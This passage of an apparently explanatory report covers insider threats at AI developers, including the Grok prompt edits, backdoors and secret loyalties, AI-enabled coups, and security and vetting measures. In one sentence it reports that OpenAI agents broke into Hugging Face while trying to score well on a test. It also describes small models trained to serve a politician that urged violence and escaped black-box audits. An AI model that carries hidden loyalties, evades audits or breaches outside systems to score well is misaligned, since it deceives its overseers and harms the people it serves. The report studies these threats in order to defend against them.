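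- publish Grok's system prompts so that anyone could inspect them;
- add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review;
- set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI named nobody in either case and announced no legal action. Musk had posted about South Africa himself, but nothing public shows who made the May edit or why. If an employee had acted on a leader's instructions, a rule against unauthorised changes would have been little help, because the leader could have authorised the change.

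Both edits directly weakened a safeguard, and the May edit, made by one person, reached all of Grok's users on X. The February edit looks like a well-meant violation by somebody who thought the instruction was good for the company. The May edit is harder to classify without knowing the motive. xAI had a warning in February that one employee could change the prompt without asking, but somebody did it again three months later.

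On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI traced this to its own update of code that supplied Grok with instructions, and did not call the update unauthorised. The update had restored old instructions that told Grok, among other things, not to fear offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. These instructions stayed active for about 16 hours. xAI apologised and removed them.

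In Reason's terms, this was an error, not a violation. Requiring a second person's approval can stop a lone employee from making a change unnoticed, but it doesn't help if the reviewer also thinks the change is harmless. Publishing the prompts was also of limited help, because outsiders could not see what other code might add to them. Testing the updated chatbot on hostile posts before release would have been more likely to catch the problem, whether or not anyone had meant harm.

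### How likely is a secret alteration?

A system prompt is easy to change and fairly easy to read. An insider with access to training could instead alter the model itself, for example by adding a *backdoor* or a *secret loyalty*. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group, and may not need a trigger.

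The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, lists insiders among the people who might attempt this, along with states and terrorist groups. IAPS's *AI Integrity* separates sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes the model advance the attacker's interests. It ranks three forms of subversion:

| Form | IAPS's assessment |
|---|---|
| Consistent political bias | Least worrying, because standard tests detect it fairly easily |
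| Basic backdoor | Already technically feasible |
| Sophisticated secret loyalty | Beyond current models, but perhaps possible in the near future |

The two Grok edits were closest to political bias, although they changed the prompt and not the model, and users noticed both. IAPS cites a 2025 backdoor case in which an outside security researcher, working alone, planted a way around the safety training of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. An employee of a developer would start with better access but would risk their career and possibly prison.

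IAPS thought that models were not capable of a sophisticated secret loyalty because they lacked the awareness and independence to scheme on somebody's behalf. That judgement may already be out of date, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed some of the independence that such a loyalty would need. Those agents were trying to score well on a test, and nobody had trained them to be secretly loyal to anyone.

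A technically possible attack may still be unlikely. Its likelihood depends on how many people could make such a change, how many would want to, and how many of those would expect to get away with it. Suppose 1,000 employees have enough access and each has a one in 10,000 chance of trying in a given year. The chance that at least one tries is then about 10% (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). If only 50 people have that access, it falls to 0.5%.

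Nobody knows the real rate, which could be ten times higher or lower. HSE's view that sabotage is rare is not much help here, because a foreign government may have a strong reason to recruit an insider at a company whose models help to write military software or analyse intelligence. An attempt can also fail. The example still suggests that guessing how trustworthy staff are is of little use without knowing how many have access.

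### Why silence proves so little

Theft is the best-documented insider offence: Ding was found guilty at trial, and Levandowski pleaded guilty. The leading public example of sabotage of model training is a disputed accusation. xAI has admitted two unauthorised edits to a prompt. No public evidence shows that an insider has covertly altered the values of a frontier model.

This pattern may partly reflect how often people commit each act, but much of it probably reflects how easy each act is to discover. A thief has to store the files somewhere and usually wants to use them, and police can search a house or a laptop. A strange prompt produces strange answers that the public can see, but a careful change to a model's training might produce nothing unusual for months.

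IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, spent several years looking for ways to detect hidden alterations to AI models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes some success, particularly with smaller models. But it calls large language models an unsolved challenge and says that nobody can yet be sure of removing an alteration completely. The programme also found that models can develop similar weaknesses without tampering, by learning the wrong patterns from ordinary training data. Someone who finds a suspicious behaviour might therefore not know whether a person put it there.

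Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about an insider, since an announcement could frighten customers, help a defendant or encourage imitators. ByteDance confirmed its intern's dismissal about two months afterwards, and only once rumours had spread. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stolen details of its technology. OpenAI had told its staff and board but not the public. The hacker was an outsider, and an employee's betrayal would probably be more embarrassing to admit.

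Even companies that want to warn one another lack good ways to do it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks possible improvements to AI security, with help from more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. Sharing information about incidents came second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other states. Some of the researchers work for Irregular, which could profit from several of the paper's recommendations, though the examples they disclose do not include incident sharing.

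A short calculation shows how little silence can tell. Suppose somebody starts out believing there is a 10% chance that an insider has secretly altered a leading model. If 90% of such alterations would have become public by now, hearing of none should lower that belief to about 1%. If only 20% would have become public, it should fall only to about 8%:

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 0.08

The starting figure of 10% is invented. In this calculation, finding no evidence of a hidden alteration always lowers the estimate a little, because there would also be no evidence if nobody had altered a model. People who already suspect an alteration sometimes wrongly treat the lack of evidence as a sign of how well somebody has hidden it.

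Outsiders could better interpret a developer's silence about tampering if the developer said who can alter its models, how it looks for unauthorised changes and how often it has found one. The developer could also have a trusted team plant harmless alterations and report how many its investigators find. If they found 18 out of 20, then finding none in a real model would be fairly reassuring, at least about the kinds of alterations the team had planted.

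## What if a company's leaders misuse their control over AI?

Most defences against insiders assume that somebody higher up is honest and will act on a warning. For example, planting harmless alterations to test a company's investigators helps only if their boss wants them to find real ones. IAPS singles out executives for this reason. They often have authority to override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence the reviews meant to check them. A head of security would probably question an engineer who asked for a copy of a model's weights at midnight, but might give the chief executive a copy without asking why, because the chief executive is their boss.

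Executives also have disadvantages as saboteurs, because colleagues notice what they do and many executives couldn't alter a training run without help. IAPS therefore worries about junior researchers too, who handle the data and weights directly and attract less attention. An executive who wanted to tamper with a model would normally need help from some of those researchers, but may need less of it as AI does more of their work.

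### The argument about AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) extend this worry from companies to countries. Their prediction starts from the fact that seizing power has always taken the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to obey orders and officials have to carry out decrees, and either group can refuse. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament.

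The next premise is that AI could do the jobs of soldiers and officials. If enough AI systems and robots obeyed a head of state, that leader would no longer need anyone else's consent. But AI would have to replace those people entirely, and governments would have to deploy it without requiring it to put the law above its commander's orders.

The third premise is that the leaders of an AI company could train its models to be secretly loyal to them. An army or ministry might test such a model, find nothing wrong and start using it. Because models increasingly help to build their successors, the model could also pass its loyalty on to them.

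Finally, a few people could keep the strongest systems for themselves. If nobody else had a model as good at hacking, strategy, persuasion or weapons design, these people could build an advantage before rivals or regulators knew about it. Developers already do a mild version of this, since they normally use models internally before the public can.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that a very small group, or even one person, could take over an established democracy. A plot would not need all three of the new elements. A president who openly commands obedient robots would not need secretly loyal AI, but a chief executive without an army would need either that or sole access to the best models. Refuting the case for one element would therefore rule out only some routes to power.

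Anyone who used AI to replace the people who might refuse to take part would have to trust the AI, because few people would be left who could stop it if it turned out to have aims of its own. That risk should deter a careful plotter, but it also makes a careless attempt more dangerous for everyone else.

### Could a leader hide a loyalty in a model?

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small language models to serve a particular politician. If a user held extreme views that would help the politician, the models usually encouraged the user to act on them, even through violence or sabotage. In other conversations, the models behaved like ordinary assistants.

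The researchers then audited the models with five standard techniques that didn't involve looking inside them. When the auditor didn't know whom the model served, none of the techniques revealed the loyalty, even if the auditor knew what kind of conversation triggered it. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the most successful technique worked in 17% of attempts on one model and less often on the others.

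Checking the training data worked better than testing the finished model. Another language model picked out poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, although a larger share of its alarms were false at that level. But a company's leaders decide who may read its training data, so an outside auditor who receives only the finished model has to rely on the kind of test that found nothing.

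These loyalties were narrow, and the models were far weaker than today's best. The experiment can't show whether anyone could build a loyalty that works across many situations, or whether examining a model's internal workings would expose it.

### What Volkswagen's software does and doesn't show

IAPS cites Volkswagen, Enron and Theranos as evidence that concentrated power without accountability is a substantial risk. Volkswagen is the closest parallel to a secret loyalty. From 2009 to 2015, it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. The software ran the pollution controls fully during tests and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Outside researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen agreed to a US settlement of up to $14.7 billion, and in 2017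 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

The Volkswagen emissions case shows that a large company can sell a product designed to behave well only when tested, and that engineers and managers can keep this secret for years. It is much weaker evidence about chief executives. US prosecutors charged Volkswagen's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018, but he has denied wrongdoing, and the employees American courts sent to prison were an engineer and a manager. Staff who would tolerate cheating on an exhaust test to sell cars might still balk at helping their boss take over a government.

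A secret loyalty in an AI model could also be harder to find than Volkswagen's emissions cheating, which anyone could test for by buying a car and driving it with a gas analyser in the back. Outsiders would have little chance of seeing a loyalty that appeared only when the model was used inside a ministry, and investigators can't read a model's weights as they can read ordinary software.

Enron and Theranos are better examples of leaders escaping review. Enron's board waived the company's code of conduct to let its finance chief run partnerships that did business with Enron. Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos, controlled most of the shareholder votes while the company misled investors about its blood tests. IAPS chose all three companies because they went wrong, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often powerful executives abuse their position.

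### Would staff, the law or rivals prevent it?

No leader of an AI company is publicly known to have given a model a secret loyalty or used one to seize power. That is mildly reassuring about the past but weaker evidence about a future in which AI does most of the research, and the shift toward that future has already begun. The creator of Claude Code reported that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025, according to IAPS, and METR later attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI.

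Staff are a stronger obstacle, because a plot could succeed only if many of them failed to notice it or tolerated it. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 5% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. If 100 people know, the chance that nobody talks is about 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰). With 20 people it rises to 36%, and with three it is 86%. The 5% figure is invented, and the Volkswagen case suggests that colleagues' decisions to stay silent are not independent. Still, a plot is much less likely to be exposed if AI can replace most of the people who would otherwise have to know about it.

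A model could refuse or raise the alarm instead. But all copies of a model share the same weights, so a million copies don't provide a million separate chances of refusal. If somebody has trained the objection out of the model, it is missing from every copy.

The law deters executives too, though it leaves gaps. According to IAPS, US espionage law clearly applies if a foreign government is involved. Other cases would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but it appears to be untested against employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model. A chief executive could plausibly claim to have authorised the change. Prosecutors also need evidence, and AI could leave them with fewer human witnesses.

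Competition limits what a leader can do with a model as long as other companies have models about as good. If a better model speeds up research on the next one, a lead of a few months could grow until rivals no longer provide much of a check. But the speed-up could help every company equally, and it isn't clear which effect will be stronger. Competition also does little about a model that is secretly loyal to a company's leader, since customers who can't detect the loyalty have no reason to switch.

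### When may an owner give a model a point of view?

Companies routinely direct their models, often in their own interest. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which publicly describes how its models should behave, lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. An AI company may lawfully have an editorial line, as newspapers do. IAPS argues that the distinction between "editorial standards" and "enforced loyalty" is already blurred in human organisations, and that AI could remove it.

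Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, offer three questions for judging whether a use of power is legitimate. The document sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and the company uses it in training. The questions ask whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections, the press or other institutions can hold the person to account, and whether the person acts openly. Here they are applied to some invented cases:

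| What the owner does | Fair process? | Accountable? | Open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a shop's chatbot recommend the shop's own brands | Yes | Yes, customers can go elsewhere | Usually obvious |
| Announces that its chatbot will defend one party's views | Yes | Yes, while good alternatives exist | Yes |
| Trains in the same views but advertises the chatbot as neutral | No, it deceives users | Barely, since few people know to object | No |
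| Trains a coding model to give the owner secret access to customers' systems | No | No | No |

The second case is the hardest. A small company that sells an openly partisan chatbot is exercising ordinary freedom of speech. If most of a country gets its news through that chatbot, the owner has far more influence over elections, even though the product and the rule are the same. People will reasonably disagree about when that influence becomes too great, and an employee who dislikes the owner's politics may call it misuse too soon.

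Secrecy is easier to judge. A company can keep its training methods confidential without misleading anyone about whose interests the model serves. If xAI's leaders had approved the February 2025 instruction that shielded Musk, they would still have been hiding it from users. Requiring companies to disclose any instruction to favour their owners would cover the third and fourth cases without banning the second, but it would not stop a leader who seized power openly.

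### Rules that apply to the company itself

Anthropic's constitution has the most explicit rule against helping the company's own leaders seize power illegitimately. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself." They list hidden loyalties among the illegitimate ways to gain power. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of the few things Claude must never do, whatever its instructions.

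Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, people at the company who try to bypass its official processes for training or overseeing Claude lose their authority over it, and Claude no longer has to support their efforts to correct it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, calls the treatment of conscientious objection the constitution's most striking feature.

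A leader who expected Claude to refuse could first have it retrained to comply. Claude's constitution tells it not to resist retraining by its legitimate overseers, and Anthropic's official processes have the final say on safety, so a leader who captured those processes would look legitimate. A leader could also divide a plot into harmless-looking tasks, since the absolute prohibitions mainly apply when Claude knows, or thinks it quite likely, that it is doing something forbidden.

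Letting Claude fight back against leaders who misuse their control would be risky, because a model with mistaken beliefs might decide that honest managers were plotting a coup and sabotage their attempts to correct it. Askell and Carlsmith therefore ask Claude to decline and object openly, without lying, sabotaging or escaping. That seems right while nobody can verify a model's judgement, but it means people have to supply the stronger checks.

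By contrast, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that OpenAI's Spec is the only source of the highest-ranking instructions, so an employee should not be able to override them with a message to the model. The October 2026 version also tells models to flag evidence that someone has compromised their oversight. It keeps the company's "red-line principles", which, according to LLMBase, include public commitments about OpenAI's own products. But OpenAI writes the Spec and trains the models on it (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026), so its leaders could change the rules as well as break them.

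Both sets of rules are public and in use, which gives staff and outsiders a standard to hold the companies to, but they are not guarantees. OpenAI describes the Spec as partly a target for its models' behaviour, and Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* points out that Anthropic's constitution is an alignment tool, not a source of legal liability. The constitution also covers only general-access Claude models, leaving out some specialised ones, and a leader planning misuse would presumably prefer a model the public never sees.

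### Who can stop a chief executive?

An article in Lawfare argues that the real power lies with the corporation, not the model. If so, the most important checks are those on who can change the model. One proposal would require several people in separate parts of the company to approve any change to a model's training or standing instructions. The rule would have to apply to the chief executive, who should not be able to fire the approvers for refusing.

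Askell and Carlsmith write that Anthropic has internal mechanisms meant to stop its own official channels from training or deploying Claude harmfully, and that it hopes to strengthen them. They don't say what the mechanisms are, so outsiders can't judge whether these would restrain a determined leader. Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the constitution also doesn't explain who must approve changes to it. He accepts that it is too early to make the document hard to amend. Anthropic could still name who approves amendments and publish every change.

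Another check is a record that leaders can't erase. IAPS recommends tamper-proof logs and digital signatures on saved versions of a model, so that nobody can swap in an altered one unnoticed. The log should show who changed the training data, what they changed and who approved it. It would deter a chief executive only if somebody the executive didn't control held a copy and read it. No leading developer seems to have shown publicly that it has set this up.

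Boards already have the formal power to remove executives, but may not be able to use it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. The episode shows that a board can lose to a leader whom the staff support, though it isn't evidence that Altman had misused AI. If AI replaced most of those employees, their threat to leave would matter less, whether they were defending a leader or opposing one.

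Anthropic has tried to give its board some independence through a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. This protects against some commercial pressure, but directors can't act on an AI's secret loyalty to the company's leaders unless they know about it.

Governments could require inspections and demand access to records that a company's board never sees. But Davidson and colleagues warn that heads of state might also attempt a coup, so giving one government control over the strongest models could move the danger from the company to the government. They recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and that developers share their most powerful models with more than one institution. Buying from several suppliers makes a secret loyalty built into one supplier's AI less useful. Sharing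 the models is harder to do safely, because each additional institution with access is another place where someone could steal or misuse them.

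## Which security measures limit insiders, and what do they cost?

Each employee with access to a model adds to the risk that someone will steal or alter it. Companies can make it harder for one person to do harm, or make it more likely that somebody notices. Both approaches take time and money, and they reduce trust. Hardly any of the evidence on how well they work comes from AI companies.

### Fewer people with access

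Suppose each person who can copy a model's weights has a 0.1% chance of abusing that access in a given year. With n such people, the chance that at least one abuses it in that year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The last column gives the chance that at least two of them would be willing to abuse their access, which matters if the company requires two people to approve each copy.

| People with access | At least one willing abuser | At least two |
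|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 200 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.1% |

The 0.1% rate is invented, and is ten times the one in the earlier example about secret alterations.

The formula also holds only if people act independently. But a spy may recruit a colleague, and a round of layoffs can anger hundreds of people at once. If abusers always came in pairs, the chance of a case among the 50 would fall to about 2.5%, but a two-person rule would not stop pairs who could approve each other's requests.

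Most staff can do their jobs without being able to copy a model's weights. The American research organisation RAND (2024) pointed out that they can usually work through an interface that lets them use the model but makes the weights hard to copy. Access limits also have to cover AI tools, because an assistant that can search every file may show employees the contents of files they don't have permission to open.

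Reducing access can be harder than it sounds. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor working as a system administrator, copied a huge number of secret files from the US National Security Agency. Its director then announced that the agency would cut its roughly 1,000 system administrators by 90%. Three years later, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access. An AI company's promise to limit access is similarly hard to assess until somebody counts the people who still have access.

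If the danger comes from a company's leaders, tighter access has a drawback, because it leaves fewer people who could notice and object.

### Approvals and records

Two-person approval stops one employee from taking a critical action alone, such as copying the weights or rewriting a system prompt. Software has to enforce the rule, or somebody may get around the review, as happened with Grok's instructions at xAI. The rule works best when it covers only a few important actions, because people who must approve many requests tend to stop checking them carefully.

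*Separation of duties* divides a process so that nobody controls all of it. For example, one engineer prepares the training data, another starts the training, and a third decides whether the finished model passes its tests. An engineer who poisoned the data could not approve the resulting model. A small team may struggle to find three people who understand the same work.

A *tamper-evident log* makes it hard to hide an action afterwards. It relies on a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data and that changes whenever the data does. Each entry in the log contains the hash of the entry before it. If somebody alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41, and correcting entry 41 creates a mismatch with entry 42. An administrator could still rewrite every later entry, so somebody outside the administrator's control must keep a copy of the latest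 hash.

Signed records can reveal whether somebody altered a model after it was approved. When a company approves a version, it calculates a hash of the weights and signs the hash with a private key. A server can then check the signature before loading the model and reject any altered version. A valid signature doesn't show that the model is safe, because an insider could have trained in a backdoor before the approval.

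### What vetting and monitoring miss

*Vetting* means checking someone's history, finances and foreign ties before giving them access. It can keep out a person with a record of fraud or an obvious conflict of interest, but it has failed even at intelligence agencies. Vetting at hiring could not have caught Aldrich Ames, who had worked at the CIA for more than 20 years when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He then passed two polygraph tests before his arrest in 1994. Vetting also missed Ana Montes, who was already working for Cuba when she joined the US Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985 and stayed there until her arrest in 2001.

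Nuclear plants screen their workers too. In August 2014 somebody drained the oil from the main turbine of Belgium's Doel 4 reactor, and the damage kept the reactor shut for months. Investigators suspected an insider but never publicly identified a culprit. Vetting may still be useful despite these failures, because nobody can count the spies and saboteurs it kept out.

Since people can change after they are hired, many organisations also monitor staff for unusual behaviour, such as downloading files unrelated to their work. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee (2015) found that losses from theft fell by about 22% at 392 American restaurants after they installed software to detect stealing by staff. But false alarms are a much bigger problem when monitoring for espionage and sabotage, because these are rare at any one company, while petty theft is common in restaurants.

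The US National Research Council (2003) illustrated the problem with a hypothetical polygraph programme for 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies, the same one-in-1,000 rate as in the access example. If the examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 innocent people would also fail. A higher threshold for failing would cut that number to 39 but catch only two spies. Software that flags unusual behaviour has the same trade-off, so an alert justifies further investigation but not punishment.

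### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report drew on interviews with 32 experts to define five security levels for model weights, each based on the attack it should withstand. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct attack methods in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND urged companies to start by reducing the number of people with access to weights, setting up insider-threat programmes and having outsiders simulate attacks.

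Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended the levels to research secrets, the techniques and know-how that improve models. The table gives examples of the measures affecting staff that they add at each level. Each level also includes all the measures from lower levels.

| Level | Attack it should usually stop | Added measures that affect staff |
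|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with several days and $1,000 | Few beyond basic computer security |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures; protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Screening new hires; spot checks; software that flags unusual behaviour |
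| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and a state's resources | Two-person access; travel rules; reporting relationships; compulsory holidays |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with years, $1 billion and a state's resources | Cleared staff; no remote work on the secrets; living quarters on site |

Compulsory holidays give a colleague who takes over the work a chance to notice something wrong. Level 3 is meant to stop insiders such as disgruntled employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider agents placed in the company by a foreign state harder to stop, and think even the level 5 clearances are an imperfect defence against them.

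Ideas are harder to protect than weights, mainly because they are smaller. RAND estimated in 2024 that the weights of a leading model took up terabytes. A company can keep such a file on a few servers and limit how fast data leaves them. At one megabyte per second, copying one terabyte would take nearly 12 days, which gives security staff time to notice. But an important idea may fit into a few sentences, and many researchers need to know it to do their jobs. It also turns up in code, documents, chat messages and conversations. Experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which today's language models rely on, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

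Someone who steals a model's weights gets a working model immediately. A stolen technique is useful only to someone with the chips and engineers to apply it, but it can improve every model they build afterwards. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival developer 16 months behind could cut its computing needs to about a quarter of their previous level by stealing the techniques it lacked.

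The levels are based on expert judgement, not measured results. The 20 experts behind the 2026 version largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 and about the importance of insiders, but disagreed about the expensive measures. Most of those from intelligence backgrounds thought precautions such as soundproofed and electronically shielded rooms were essential against hostile states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted they were worth the money. The experts mostly accepted both the threat and the cost, but differed over whether a company's secrets justified the disruption.

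### What AI companies say they have done

Anthropic said in its February 2026 risk report that its security standard did not cover sophisticated insiders, and that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

AI companies have hired more counterintelligence staff. Anthropic hired 33 between January and mid-November 2026, up from 14 in 2025, according to workforce data cited in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). OpenAI's hiring rose from nine to 22. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some of the new staff come from US intelligence agencies. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000, so Anthropic's 33 hires probably cost it between $7 million and $17 million a year in salaries.

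Nvidia, which makes AI chips, hired 16. A former FBI officer told Fortune that by the time security staff raise concerns about an executive's relationship with a suspected spy, the executive may be unwilling to listen.

OpenAI has also begun to change how it controls access to its code. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that staff had complained about security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Anyone with access to the main code repository could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them. In August a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one source. OpenAI says it has restricted access to sensitive work, keeps much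 of the most sensitive work in separate repositories, and does not store model weights in the main one.

These reports describe spending and intentions but not results. No leading developer seems to have published how many insiders its controls have stopped, how many innocent employees they have flagged, or how often simulated insiders get past them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic's 33 hires have made its models safer.

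### Reports to regulators and help with vetting

Developers use their best models internally for weeks or months before release, sometimes in versions without the usual safety filters. An insider with such a version could do more harm than a member of the public. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, propose that developers regularly tell regulators:

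- roughly how many people have each kind of access, including access to the weights and to versions with fewer filters;
- how they vet staff for the riskiest roles;
- how many people they have flagged as possible risks, and how many broke security rules;
- how they log and monitor use of the models, and what happened in simulated insider attacks.

Developers would report every three months, and within 14 days if a change undermined their earlier safety case. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but let them decide most of the details.

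Delaney and colleagues want the information about insiders to go into a confidential annex, because it could help a thief. That is sensible, but the public would then have to rely on the regulator to spot a weak programme. The access counts would probably be the most useful part, because they are hard to present in a flattering way and a regulator could ask why a number had doubled.

Private companies have difficulty vetting applicants for links to foreign intelligence services because they can't look up what the government knows about an applicant. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, suggested giving developers more access to government vetting programmes. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered agencies to form security partnerships with willing companies by early October, which could include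 help with vetting. Gekker and colleagues also identified vetting designed for AI as a priority, but it was not among their experts' ten most important, which included tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights.

Requiring full government clearances would exclude much of the workforce. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), which is about bringing outside experts into government during a crisis, warns that clearances take too long and that some are open only to US citizens.

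Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends stricter checks for employees whose access would let them do more damage. Most employees would need only a basic check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who use unreleased models or test them for weapons knowledge would also answer questions about foreign contacts. Only the few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would face checks like those for a security clearance.

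### Slower research

Controls slow research most when they stop people from sharing ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect companies to notice the constraints at level 3, and think levels 4 and 5 would probably change how a company works. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, but at level 5 nobody could work in more than one of the most secret areas.

Nobody seems to have measured how much secrecy between staff slows work at an AI company. Richard Feynman described an example from Los Alamos, where he worked on the atomic bomb. Young technicians doing calculations there without knowing their purpose had finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them what they were working on, they finished nine in three months. Secrecy may not explain the whole difference, because the technicians also found better methods and Feynman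 was telling the story decades later.

Los Alamos also shows why security officers want such barriers. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, let scientists discuss their work across departments, and one of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed what he learned to the Soviet Union. British security officers had vetted Fuchs several times.

### Suspicion by nationality

Excluding foreigners would be simpler than vetting them, but very disruptive. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and barred its own foreign staff from using them. The department lifted the restriction 18 days later.

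Nationality is also a poor guide to loyalty. The spies Aldrich Ames and Ana Montes were both American citizens. US rules for military technology already let some organisations judge foreign employees by their contacts and conduct, though the government's policy is still to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security accepts that companies may have to exclude Chinese staff from some weapons-related tests, but not from models altogether.

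A false accusation can do great harm. In 1999 prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist at Los Alamos, with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear secrets. He spent nine months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count. Prosecutors dropped the other 58, and the judge apologised to him. Suspicion also affects people who are never accused. After a government campaign against Chinese espionage, Yu Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, and 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers. Scientists who felt unsafe may have been more likely to answer the survey.

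Privacy law gives job applicants some protection but can hinder vetting. If a Californian employer pays an outside firm to investigate an applicant, the applicant can generally ask for a copy of the report. A specialist in economic espionage told the US Senate that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they don't want a suspected spy to read the findings. Just Security suggests the government could keep the sensitive evidence and give the company only a recommendation. But an innocent applicant would then have no way to correct a mistake, so the arrangement would need an independent reviewer who could see the evidence and hear an appeal.

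### Monitoring and legitimate complaints

Monitoring can also damage the trust it depends on, because colleagues are often the first to notice that something is wrong. Chase Thiel and colleagues (2022) gave 200 American workers a chance to cheat on a task, and those told they were under surveillance cheated more. The researchers think monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct, and found the effect weaker among those who felt fairly treated. In the restaurant study, however, monitoring reduced theft, so its effect may depend on how an employer introduces it and responds to alerts.

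For safety, the most worrying drawback of monitoring is that it may discourage staff from reporting dangers. An employee gathering evidence that the company skipped a test may look much like a spy, because both open files outside their usual work and copy them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection at level 2, but at level 4 they add close surveillance of staff and company review of what employees publish.

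Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company is punishing a leak or a complaint. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, accusing him of leaking information. He said that the document he had shared was harmless, and that he was dismissed partly because he had sent the board a memo about poor security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

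A company could reduce this conflict by keeping its channel for safety complaints outside the monitoring system. When an alert concerns someone who has recently complained, a person who does not report to the managers involved should decide how to respond. Staff would need to know both rules in advance, or they might still keep quiet.

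## Which working practices catch errors before they do harm?

An engineer might leave a sandbox connected to the internet, notice an hour later, close the connection and tell nobody. If the company punishes mistakes, the engineer has good reason to keep quiet, and a colleague may then make the same mistake. Airlines, railways and hospitals have spent decades trying to learn from such errors before somebody gets hurt. The evidence for their methods is uneven, and AI developers have published very little about how well these methods work.

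### Reporting near misses

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

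The accident led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began work in April 1976, according to ASRS's own account, *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, funds the system, but NASA runs it because pilots have less to fear from an agency that can't punish them.

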